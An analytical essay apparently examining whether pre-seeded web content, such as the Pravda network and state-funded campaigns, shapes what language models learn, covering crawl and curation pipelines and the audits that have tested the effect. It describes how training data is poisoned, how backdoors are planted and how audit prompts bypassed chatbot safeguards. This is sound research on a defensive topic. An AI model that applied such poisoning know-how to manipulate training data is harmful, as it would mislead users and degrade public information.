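# Can content published before an event shape what language models learn about it?

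## How a web page becomes something a model says

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developer collects a very large body of writing, mostly from the public web, and trains the program to predict what comes next. Nearly everything the finished model can state about the world comes from that collection. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can in principle add to the collection. Pre-seeding means publishing material before an event so that crawlers, the programs that gather web pages in bulk, collect it and it affects what models later say about the event. State propagandists have an obvious motive to try this, as do companies with a product to launch. But there are many steps between a published page and a model's answer, and the page can be dropped at most of them.

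### From the page to the training corpus

An article posted on a small website in April can't enter a model's training data until a crawler fetches it. The best-known public collection of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a free archive that is released roughly monthly and that developers use to build many training corpora. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. No crawl covers the whole web, so the April article may enter the archive in May, in September, or never.

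The large developers also run their own crawlers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one called ClaudeBot in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. ClaudeBot collects public pages, skips anything behind a password, and follows robots.txt, the file where a site's owner says what crawlers may visit. Anthropic combines these pages with public and private datasets and with text generated by other models.

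A crawler stores a page's raw code, and a second program extracts the readable text. Some pages yield no text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, gives the example of Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites whose articles load only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, and the lab found no article text in the archived pages it checked. When extraction works, it discards menus, adverts and often the date. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web corpora, reports that a common extraction tool does not reliably recover publication dates. It also lists four widely used corpora (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) whose makers extract no such page information. Unless an article mentions its date in the text, a model may well train on it without one.

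Few leading developers publish what happens next in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 104 Common Crawl releases, the last from the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-copies, the team kept the one that Common Crawl had fetched most recently. So if a hundred sites carry the April article word for word, roughly one copy remains, and if its publisher later adds a short correction, the corrected version is more likely to be kept.

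Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use, a step called mixing. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands based on a classifier's scores. In one of their worked examples, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times, so the April article might be left out or included seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Web pages made up 76.1% of those tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same process, plus a classifier for sensitive content, for a newer model that used Common Crawl pages up to October 2025.

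Curation consists of extraction, filtering, deduplication and mixing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) describe three conditions for a text to be included: someone must be able to place it on a page, the crawl and extraction must capture it, and curation must let it through. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so it is near zero if any one of them is. For text left in comment sections, Graf and colleagues estimate the product at about 0.13%.

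### From the corpus to an answer

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The April article contributes a small adjustment among an enormous number of others, and the finished model does not store it as a document. The model usually processes texts in an order unrelated to their dates. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

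Many developers add a shorter training stage on selected material. For Olmo 3, this "midtraining" used 100 billion tokens. Much of the material was mathematics and code, and about a fifth came from higher-quality Common Crawl pages. It also included question-and-answer sets generated from Wikipedia and Reddit, so what people write on popular sites can enter training a second time in rewritten form.

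Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. This stage is comparatively short. Producing the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. A developer has little reason to teach the model about any one election during post-training, but this stage can still weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival firms, such as Boeing and Airbus, in small models and then trained the models to follow instructions. A model with 65 million parameters (another word for weights) kept about 40% of the planted effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Both models are tiny next to commercial systems, so the trend may not hold at much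 larger sizes.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Models are released some months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, for example, lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. It lists the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the "training data cutoff" separately. The two dates are the same for this model, but they can differ because people keep writing about a month long after it ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same January 2026 cutoff for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, so a page that enters the training data before that cutoff may affect more than one release.

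A single cutoff date can also make a training corpus look more current than it is. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its collection of scientific papers in LaTeX from April 2023. A model can therefore be trained on news reports of an event alongside an encyclopedia from before it.

When a user asks a question, the model may answer from its weights alone or search the web first, which is called retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search separately, as a tool. A developer can also add recent facts to the instructions that accompany every conversation. The instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, describe a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and state that Claude knows about it "only from this notice".

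DFRLab points out that developers trying to undo an influence campaign can block an offending site from being retrieved when a model answers. Blocking the site doesn't undo the influence of text that has already shaped the weights, and the lab considers full retraining the only fix for that. This is probably too strong, since instruction training removed much of the planted effect in experiments by Graf and colleagues, though it didn't delete the source of the effect.

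Memory is also easy to mistake for belief. DFRLab gave a base model the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, and the model produced the rest almost word for word. This is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but it does not establish that an assistant built on that model would tell a user the article's claims were true. A model's beliefs, as the term is used here, are what it asserts and relies on across differently worded questions and tasks. The term implies nothing about inner experience. Testing for belief therefore takes more than one question. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which measures how deeply models believe false facts that researchers have implanted, uses several kinds of evaluation, and their results do not always agree.

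### What counts as pre-seeding

Pre-seeded content can be true or false. Common Crawl has published a blog post entitled "From SEO to AIO: Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data", and offers site owners a free guide to checking whether AI systems can reach their pages. A carmaker that posts specifications before a launch, with future chatbots in mind, is pre-seeding, and so is a ministry that publishes a false account of a trial before it opens. The ministry's account is also data poisoning, the broader term for placing text in training data to change a model's behaviour.

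A backdoor is a different kind of data poisoning, in which a planted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Whoever plants it can choose a phrase that nobody else uses, so no other text competes with it. A pre-seeded claim has to appear in answers to ordinary questions from people who have never heard of its author, on a subject that others can also write about. Findings about how easily backdoors can be planted therefore do not automatically apply to pre-seeded claims.

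Ordinary bias in the corpus works by the same mechanism as pre-seeding and differs only in intent. If most English-language writing about a border dispute comes from one side, models will tend to favor that side's view without anyone having planned it. An observer could not tell from the answers alone whether the bias was deliberate.

Search manipulation after an event affects a model's answers through retrieval. Someone who pushes a false story up the search results on election night can affect answers within hours, but the effect ends when the search engine or the developer removes the page. Pre-seeding is slow and hard to aim, but it does not depend on what a search returns that day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant for AI crawlers rather than human readers. The term covers text published before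 or after an event, and that text can affect both search results and training data, so only some studies of LLM grooming are about pre-seeding.

Publishers can write about a scheduled event, such as an election, trial or product launch, months ahead, using its date and the names involved. A model then has to repeat something it read. Nobody can do this for an earthquake or a bank failure, but a publisher can spread a general account, for instance that blackouts in a certain country are always sabotage, and hope that a model applies it when the next blackout happens. This is much harder for the model, because it has to extend a pattern to an event that none of the pages mentioned.

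### One election, three models

In a hypothetical example, a country will vote on 1 October using new counting machines. On 1 April a group publishes 300 pages claiming that the machines alter votes. Hardly anyone else writes about the machines before the campaign, so by the end of July there are only 100 other pages on them. That number grows to 2,000 by the end of October, after a widely discussed election, and to 30,000 a year later, with audits, court rulings and academic studies. The example assumes, in the group's favour, that every page has the same chance of reaching a corpus.

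A model with a cutoff at the end of July learned nothing about the result in training, so it cannot identify the winner without search. It can still answer questions about the machines, and three-quarters of its training text about them came from the group. Claude Fable 5.2 and the three other current models in Anthropic's *Models overview* all have cutoffs in June 2026, so people asking them about the US midterm elections of 3 November are using models trained only on pre-election text. Search can supply the result, but it is less clear whether it also overrides what a model has already learned about the machines. The planted pages' influence on the July model therefore depends on whether enough of them entered the corpus. There was almost no opposing content about the machines, and researchers call such a subject a data void.

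A model with a cutoff at the end of October has training data that extends just past the vote. The planted share has fallen to 13%, and the remaining pages are mostly early reports. The audits do not exist yet. If the developer was as lax about keeping its encyclopedia data current as the Olmo team, that data may predate the election. In April, "the machines will switch votes" was a prediction that the counting could have refuted. Without the sentence's date, a model has no simple way to identify it as written before any ballots were counted. This model therefore tests whether a small amount of early coverage can outweigh what was published before the vote, and whether training preserves enough information about dates and sources to help.

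By the following October, the planted pages make up 1% of the writing on the machines. Even if they have vanished from the live web by then, they can remain in a corpus that includes old crawls, like the one behind Olmo 3, which drew on 104 crawl releases. The planted pages will have little influence on a model if influence depends on their share of the writing, but the 30,000 later pages won't weaken them if a fixed number of pages is enough. Later coverage may also determine what the model learns about the machines in general, while the planted pages remain the only source on a narrow question, such as who owns the company that built the machines.

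If the group had instead written that late results always mean fraud, without naming a country or a machine, all three models would have a fourth problem, because each would have to connect that claim to this vote without being prompted.

Some people who have looked at the evidence think seeding of this kind already works, some think the danger is overstated, and others think it works only where little else has been written. They disagree about whether seeded pages reach the training data, how many are needed, whether later coverage overrides them, whether training preserves information about dates and sources, and whether a framing carries over to events that nobody named in advance.

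## The view that seeding already works

The case for this view began with the Pravda network, a set of Russian propaganda sites that hardly anyone reads. The network copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, machine-translates them and reposts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages and politicians. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) argued that its intended audience was probably software, including the crawlers that collect text for language models.

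### Websites without readers

The American Sunlight Project counted 97 sites. To estimate their output, its researchers picked ten at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from three on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. Scaling up to all 97 sites gave about 20,000 articles every two days, or more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough, because the Serbian site alone supplied over half the articles in the sample. It is also probably too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

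The Pravda network's sites had very few visitors. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each, and half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and the translation software wrote "BRIKS" for BRICS. Russian propagandists have spent heavily when they wanted human readers, as RT did in the United States through Tenet Media, but the people behind Pravda seemed to want only to publish as many copies as possible. The project concluded that they were probably engaged in LLM grooming, and warned that a larger body of pro-Russian text is more likely to end up in a model.

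This is an inference about intent, drawn from how the sites are built, and the evidence fits other motives too. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web so that people and reference sites pick up the stories, or may be relying on readers' tendency to believe what they have seen in several places. One of its supporting arguments is also weak. Its report dates the network to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and treats the timing as a clue. Elsewhere the same report gives early 2022, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, gives April 2022. If either earlier date is right, the network was not founded with ChatGPT in mind, although its owners could have found a new use for it later.

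Mass duplication may also achieve less than it seems to. The project noted that outsiders did not know whether developers remove duplicates, but at least one team, Olmo 3's, removes nearly all of them. Some of the text still gets through. DFRLab found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, and its earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A claim that an editor copies from Pravda into Wikipedia is much more likely to enter a training corpus than the original page.

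At least one propagandist has openly stated this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He complained that existing models had learned from Western media and said they needed training "from the Russian perspective". His remarks are evidence of an ambition to influence training rather than search, but they do not show whether anyone has succeeded.

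### NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots

NewsGuard looked for the effect in chatbots' answers. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The figure spread widely and is still the one people most often cite for LLM grooming.

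The auditors chose 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. For each story they wrote three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true and asked for details, and a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. They put these prompts to ten chatbots, which gave 450 answers. NewsGuard's analysts judged that 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. They counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it included a warning to be cautious. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons, although he had not banned it.

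The audit cannot separate what a model learned in training from what it found by searching. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to Pravda articles, which is a strong sign of live search. When asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. No model on sale that March could have learned the story in training. NewsGuard also wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although it then explained the danger in terms of training. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to separate the two. Two of the chatbots cited no sources, so their scores might have been informative, but NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots.

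The audit also cannot show that the chatbots got the stories from Pravda. The network publishes no original material, so a chatbot could have taken the same claim from RT or from someone who shared a staged video. Lawfare distinguishes chatbots' accidental exposure to widely spread stories from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems, but a chatbot's answer looks the same in either case. A comparison group of false stories that Pravda had not carried would have helped. A third of the prompts were attempts to extract misinformation, so 33% is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter. Later audits have found lower rates.

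NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. That number is the American Sunlight Project's extrapolation from a few days in early 2025. NewsGuard itself saw chatbots cite 92 articles. That is still notable for a network with so few readers, and people who hold this view reasonably point out that a false answer misleads a user whether it came from training data or from search. The route matters for pre-seeding, though, because a developer can remove a page from search results in an afternoon.

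### State media in training data

The problem of search largely disappears if researchers start from the training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues did so in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which appeared in *Nature* in May and is the best evidence for this view. Five of its six studies concern China, where the ruling party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers had two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

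They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl with almost 190 million documents in Chinese. Their software compared documents by their shared runs of five consecutive words and scored each pair from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). A score of 0.2 or higher counted as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

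About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between about 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the state's wording therefore entered the corpus through other sites, so a developer who blocked official outlets would miss it.

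Waight and colleagues report that the documents matching state media, 1.64% of the corpus, outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own web address by about 41 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because it counts state media text copied anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text by the same method, the ratio fell to 12 to 1. Most of the matching documents also share only some passages with a state article, so the state did not write the full 1.64%. Even after these corrections, text about Chinese politics, where official wording would matter, contains a large amount of it.

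Commercial developers do not release their corpora, so the researchers tested whether their models had memorised the same material. They used a statistical procedure to pick out 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and a similar number typical of the other text. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for ordinary web phrases. Good guessing is unlikely to explain this, even though official Chinese is formulaic, because the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones by the researchers' measure. As with DFRLab's test on the RT article, though, recitation shows only that the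 text was in the training data.

### What 6,400 articles did to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, and pretrained it further, a method called continual pretraining. They trained one version on scripted news articles and a second on state-controlled but unscripted news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. They trained a third on random Chinese web documents of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed.

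The experiment is persuasive because its comparison versions test other explanations. If a model became more favourable to the Chinese government after training on scripted news, the cause might be Chinese text in general, since people writing in Chinese may write more favourably about China on average. The random documents test for this. The cause might also be coverage of congresses and state visits, regardless of who chose the words. The unscripted news tests for this because it covers similar topics in the same years.

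The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same English instruction training, asked it 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o chose the retrained model's answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two models were equally favourable. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted articles had the largest effect.

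The original model and the model trained on 64,000 random documents both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

There are several reasons not to apply the 80% directly to commercial models. It measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slight difference counts as much as a reversal. The researchers used LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The state articles also came last, and models tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text. Ordinary pretraining would scatter those articles among billions of other documents,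 but here nothing diluted them. The effect did survive instruction training, and the team repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1. Waight and colleagues claim only to have demonstrated a plausible mechanism, which seems right.

### The same question in two languages

The retrained Llama's shift in favor of the Chinese government was strongest in its answers to Chinese prompts. The shift also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. It appeared to some extent in English too. This suggested a way to test commercial models whose training outsiders cannot alter. If state media has influenced these models, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

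The models tested gave more favourable answers about China when prompted in Chinese than in English. Researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable, without telling them which prompt had produced which answer. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On other subjects they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. With a language model as the judge, the gap appeared in every model and was wider in the larger ones (69% for Claude Sonnet against 88% for Claude Opus, and 73% for GPT-3.5 against 84% for GPT-4o). Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer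 sites gave the same result as questions the researchers had written.

A difference between languages has other possible causes. Chinese writers may praise their government without a script, and censors remove much of what its critics write, which could also make a model favor the government. The experiment on Llama showed that scripted text had an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese text, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o is due to scripts rather than censorship or sincere opinion. Supporters of this view can answer that censorship is also a way of controlling training data, though most people who might want to seed a model can't use it.

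The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The researchers set that condition because a government can dominate the training text in Georgian far more easily than in Spanish. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government relative to the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or were slightly more critical in the local language.

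This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many other ways. Waight and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the home country, so these languages do not simply produce more favourable answers about every country. It mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. They concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but reasonably argue that only the influence of state media fits all six. The models in the main results date from 2023 and 2024, but they report that they replicated the memorisation, language and country results with the newest models available at publication.

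### Governments and firms that pay for it

If decades of state media can influence models without anyone planning it, governments and companies have a reason to do it deliberately, and some are already paying to try. The best-documented case is Israeli, because American law requires firms that work for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. In 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a company run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the agreement, in which the firm agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed the aim to the *Washington Examiner*, whose reporters counted 11 such sites, each with its own name and theme and a notice disclosing who paid for it. He said the sites corrected false claims and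 that his filings had disclosed everything.

Drop Site puts the contract at $46.5 million, but it is unclear how much of that concerns AI. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October through Havas, an advertising group. The schedule lists every payment as "Digital Advertising" and does not mention language models.

A second, smaller and newer operation is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which presents itself as an American think tank. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), an advertising firm called Piro created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency, and the institute put out more than 100 unsigned reports within days of starting to publish on 6 August 2026. Many have titles that read like questions to a chatbot. One that Piro filed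 with the Justice Department, the Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is about bias in chatbots themselves. Piro's agreement does not say its purpose is to influence AI, and Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. But 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the site includes a file meant for language models, and that Piro sells companies a service called "AI Story Optimization", which promises to shape how AI systems describe a brand.

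It is harder to establish whether any of this has worked. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but the team would not share data (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). Axios asked ChatGPT a question in the wording of one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* describes similar failures with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Drop Site reached the opposite conclusion from its own analysis of chatbot answers and training data, and had disinformation experts review that analysis. Calcalist reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity had cited the Hanover Institute's articles. Those citations came within weeks of publication, too soon to have come from training.

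The people doing this work may not be trying to influence training. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew handled the technical side for Parscale, told Axios that it was a "misconception" that anyone could persuade AI systems directly, and that the goal was to have them retrieve the client's facts when someone asks. Much of the content is also published after the events it covers. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes a coordinated run of articles beginning within days of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February. Similarly, of 100 articles that Pravda's American site published on 30 January 2025, 20 were about an air accident in Washington the day before. These campaigns show that clients will pay to influence AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has influenced training, and weaker still that anyone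 has done so before an event.

### From state media to a single event

One objection to relying on the Chinese evidence is that it comes from years of media control, not from a campaign before one election. The Chinese state had a decade, thousands of newspapers' worth of text and the power to silence competitors. A group that posts 300 pages about counting machines has none of these advantages. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, and they worry about deliberate use in the future.

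Defenders of this view can reply that seeding a narrower subject may take far less content because there is less to compete with. China's output competes with everything else written in Chinese about Xi Jinping, while the 300 pages compete with 100 others. In one experiment, 6,400 articles were enough to tilt a model's answers about a whole political system, and by the American Sunlight Project's estimate, the Pravda network publishes that many in about 15 hours. In another experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. This reply is reasonable up to a point, but neither the 6,400 articles nor the backdoor documents had any competition in those experiments.

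The Chinese evidence is also fairly close to pre-seeding, because party congresses and Central Committee meetings, two of the subjects on which the researchers looked for official wording, take place on a known timetable. State outlets can write about them beforehand, as they do afterwards, and training data that ended just before a congress would include a good deal of official text about congresses in general. But the studies did not separate articles published before a meeting from those published after it, or ask models about meetings held after their knowledge cutoffs, so they do not show whether the earlier text would have influenced what a model said about the new event.

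The other objection is that the six studies measure tone, and none tests whether models repeat specific falsehoods. They either check for official wording or compare two answers to see which is more favorable to a government, and a model can describe China's legislature warmly while getting every vote right. Tone and fact do overlap somewhat, since the Llama model that stopped calling China an autocracy had changed its answer to a yes-or-no question. Waight and colleagues also ran a small additional study of a factual topic, official vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models too, especially in languages that few other countries use. But the evidence that models repeat specific political falsehoods comes mainly from NewsGuard, whose audit could not rule out that the falsehoods came from search rather than training.

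A seeding campaign may not need to plant a false claim, though. A group that wants voters to distrust a count would gain a good deal if a model's answers always described the voting machines as "controversial", even without any claim that the machines altered votes.

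## The view that the danger is overstated

Sceptics accept that chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. They argue that this happens rarely and mostly in answer to unusual questions, and that nobody has traced it to text planted in training data. Several researchers have run their own audits, most of which found much lower rates than NewsGuard's 33%.

### Thirteen questions about the war

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions in April 2025, the month after NewsGuard published its figure. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, including whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. Three were about famous claims that mainstream outlets had repeatedly debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that the researchers had found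 only in pro-Kremlin stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the team ran four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

Only 21 of them, or 5%, supported the false claim. Thirty-four linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the story was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, while the rest treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

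Alyukov and colleagues then looked at which questions had produced the links. The three famous claims produced none, NewsGuard's questions 14, and the obscure details 20. The researchers reason that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, the sites turned up where reliable outlets had written little, so a chatbot searching the web had few other pages to use. The researchers therefore blame these gaps, known as data voids. They add that the network does not seem designed to exploit data voids, because it reposts pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them, instead of concentrating on obscure subjects. On their account, a user will see a false claim only if the question is very specific, the subject is poorly covered and the chatbot's safeguards fail.

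This argument uses links to test a theory about training, but a model that learned a claim in training can repeat it without linking to anything. Gemini supported the false claims most often, in 14 of its 104 answers, and never linked to Pravda. Those 14 answers made up two-thirds of the false answers in the study, and Gemini's links can't help explain them. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims, but they did not test for it and concede that they cannot rule it out.

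Data voids and manipulation are also compatible explanations, since a group that publishes before an event may be filling a void on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but they see no sign that this one did.

### Six thousand generated questions

Thirteen questions are too few to settle much, and the alarming audits have the same problem. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticise earlier work for using few questions, not explaining how the auditors chose them, and neglecting the randomness in models' answers. Their software instead samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news items and writes questions based on each. It then checks whether each answer makes the same argument as a known propaganda narrative, gives the Kremlin's perspective without correcting it, or cites a known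 propaganda outlet.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, even when the question was based on one, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time, and they cited reliable news sources far more often than Pravda sites.

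No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. These results and Gemini's in the smaller study suggest that the sites a chatbot cites poorly predict the claims it will repeat.

This is the best evidence on how often people are likely to get Russian propaganda when they ask a chatbot about Ukraine, and it suggests that this doesn't happen very often. It is less informative about pre-seeding, because an average over thousands of questions can be low even if models fail badly on a few of them, and someone who wants to influence one election needs to succeed only on questions about that election. Adding more questions about the war would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem.

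### An election in three languages

The audit closest to pre-seeding followed AI assistants through a scheduled event, the Latvian parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority and was an obvious target. The European Forum for Democracy and Solidarity's *Elections on the frontline of hybrid war* (2026) treats the vote as a case of Russian digital warfare. A year earlier, the investigative outlet Re:Baltica asked five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages for *Experiment* (2025), and four of the five cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sites. But the test had only four questions, and a chatbot was counted as citing such sites even if it linked to one only once.

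*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The study was carried out for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

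This study counts in the sceptics' favour, even though a third of Russian answers is a lot. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to Russian state media and institutions that publish openly under their own names. The answers were also generally factual, although they rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state. An answer that gave the correct polling date and cited a Russian ministry could still count towards the 34.6%.

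Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found that the rate at which hostile sources appeared in answers did not rise before the vote. An assistant with search can find a new page within days or weeks, so if a large campaign to seed content before the election had worked, the rate should have risen as the date approached. The researchers conclude that the differences between languages came mainly from how the assistants select sources, and that coordinated interference played little part.

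This is good evidence against a successful late surge but weaker evidence against earlier seeding, because pages already online when the researchers started collecting answers would have raised the rate from the beginning. It also doesn't test whether new pages affected training, because even Anthropic's newest models, with June cutoffs, could not have learned from anything published later.

The researchers' comparison with Sweden helps with the first of these problems. During Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. Sweden has far fewer Russian-speaking voters to target than Latvia, so most of the Latvian figure probably reflects what assistants find whenever someone asks in Russian. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues link the rest to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Russia has spent years trying to influence. That resembles the indirect influence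 Waight and colleagues found in training data.

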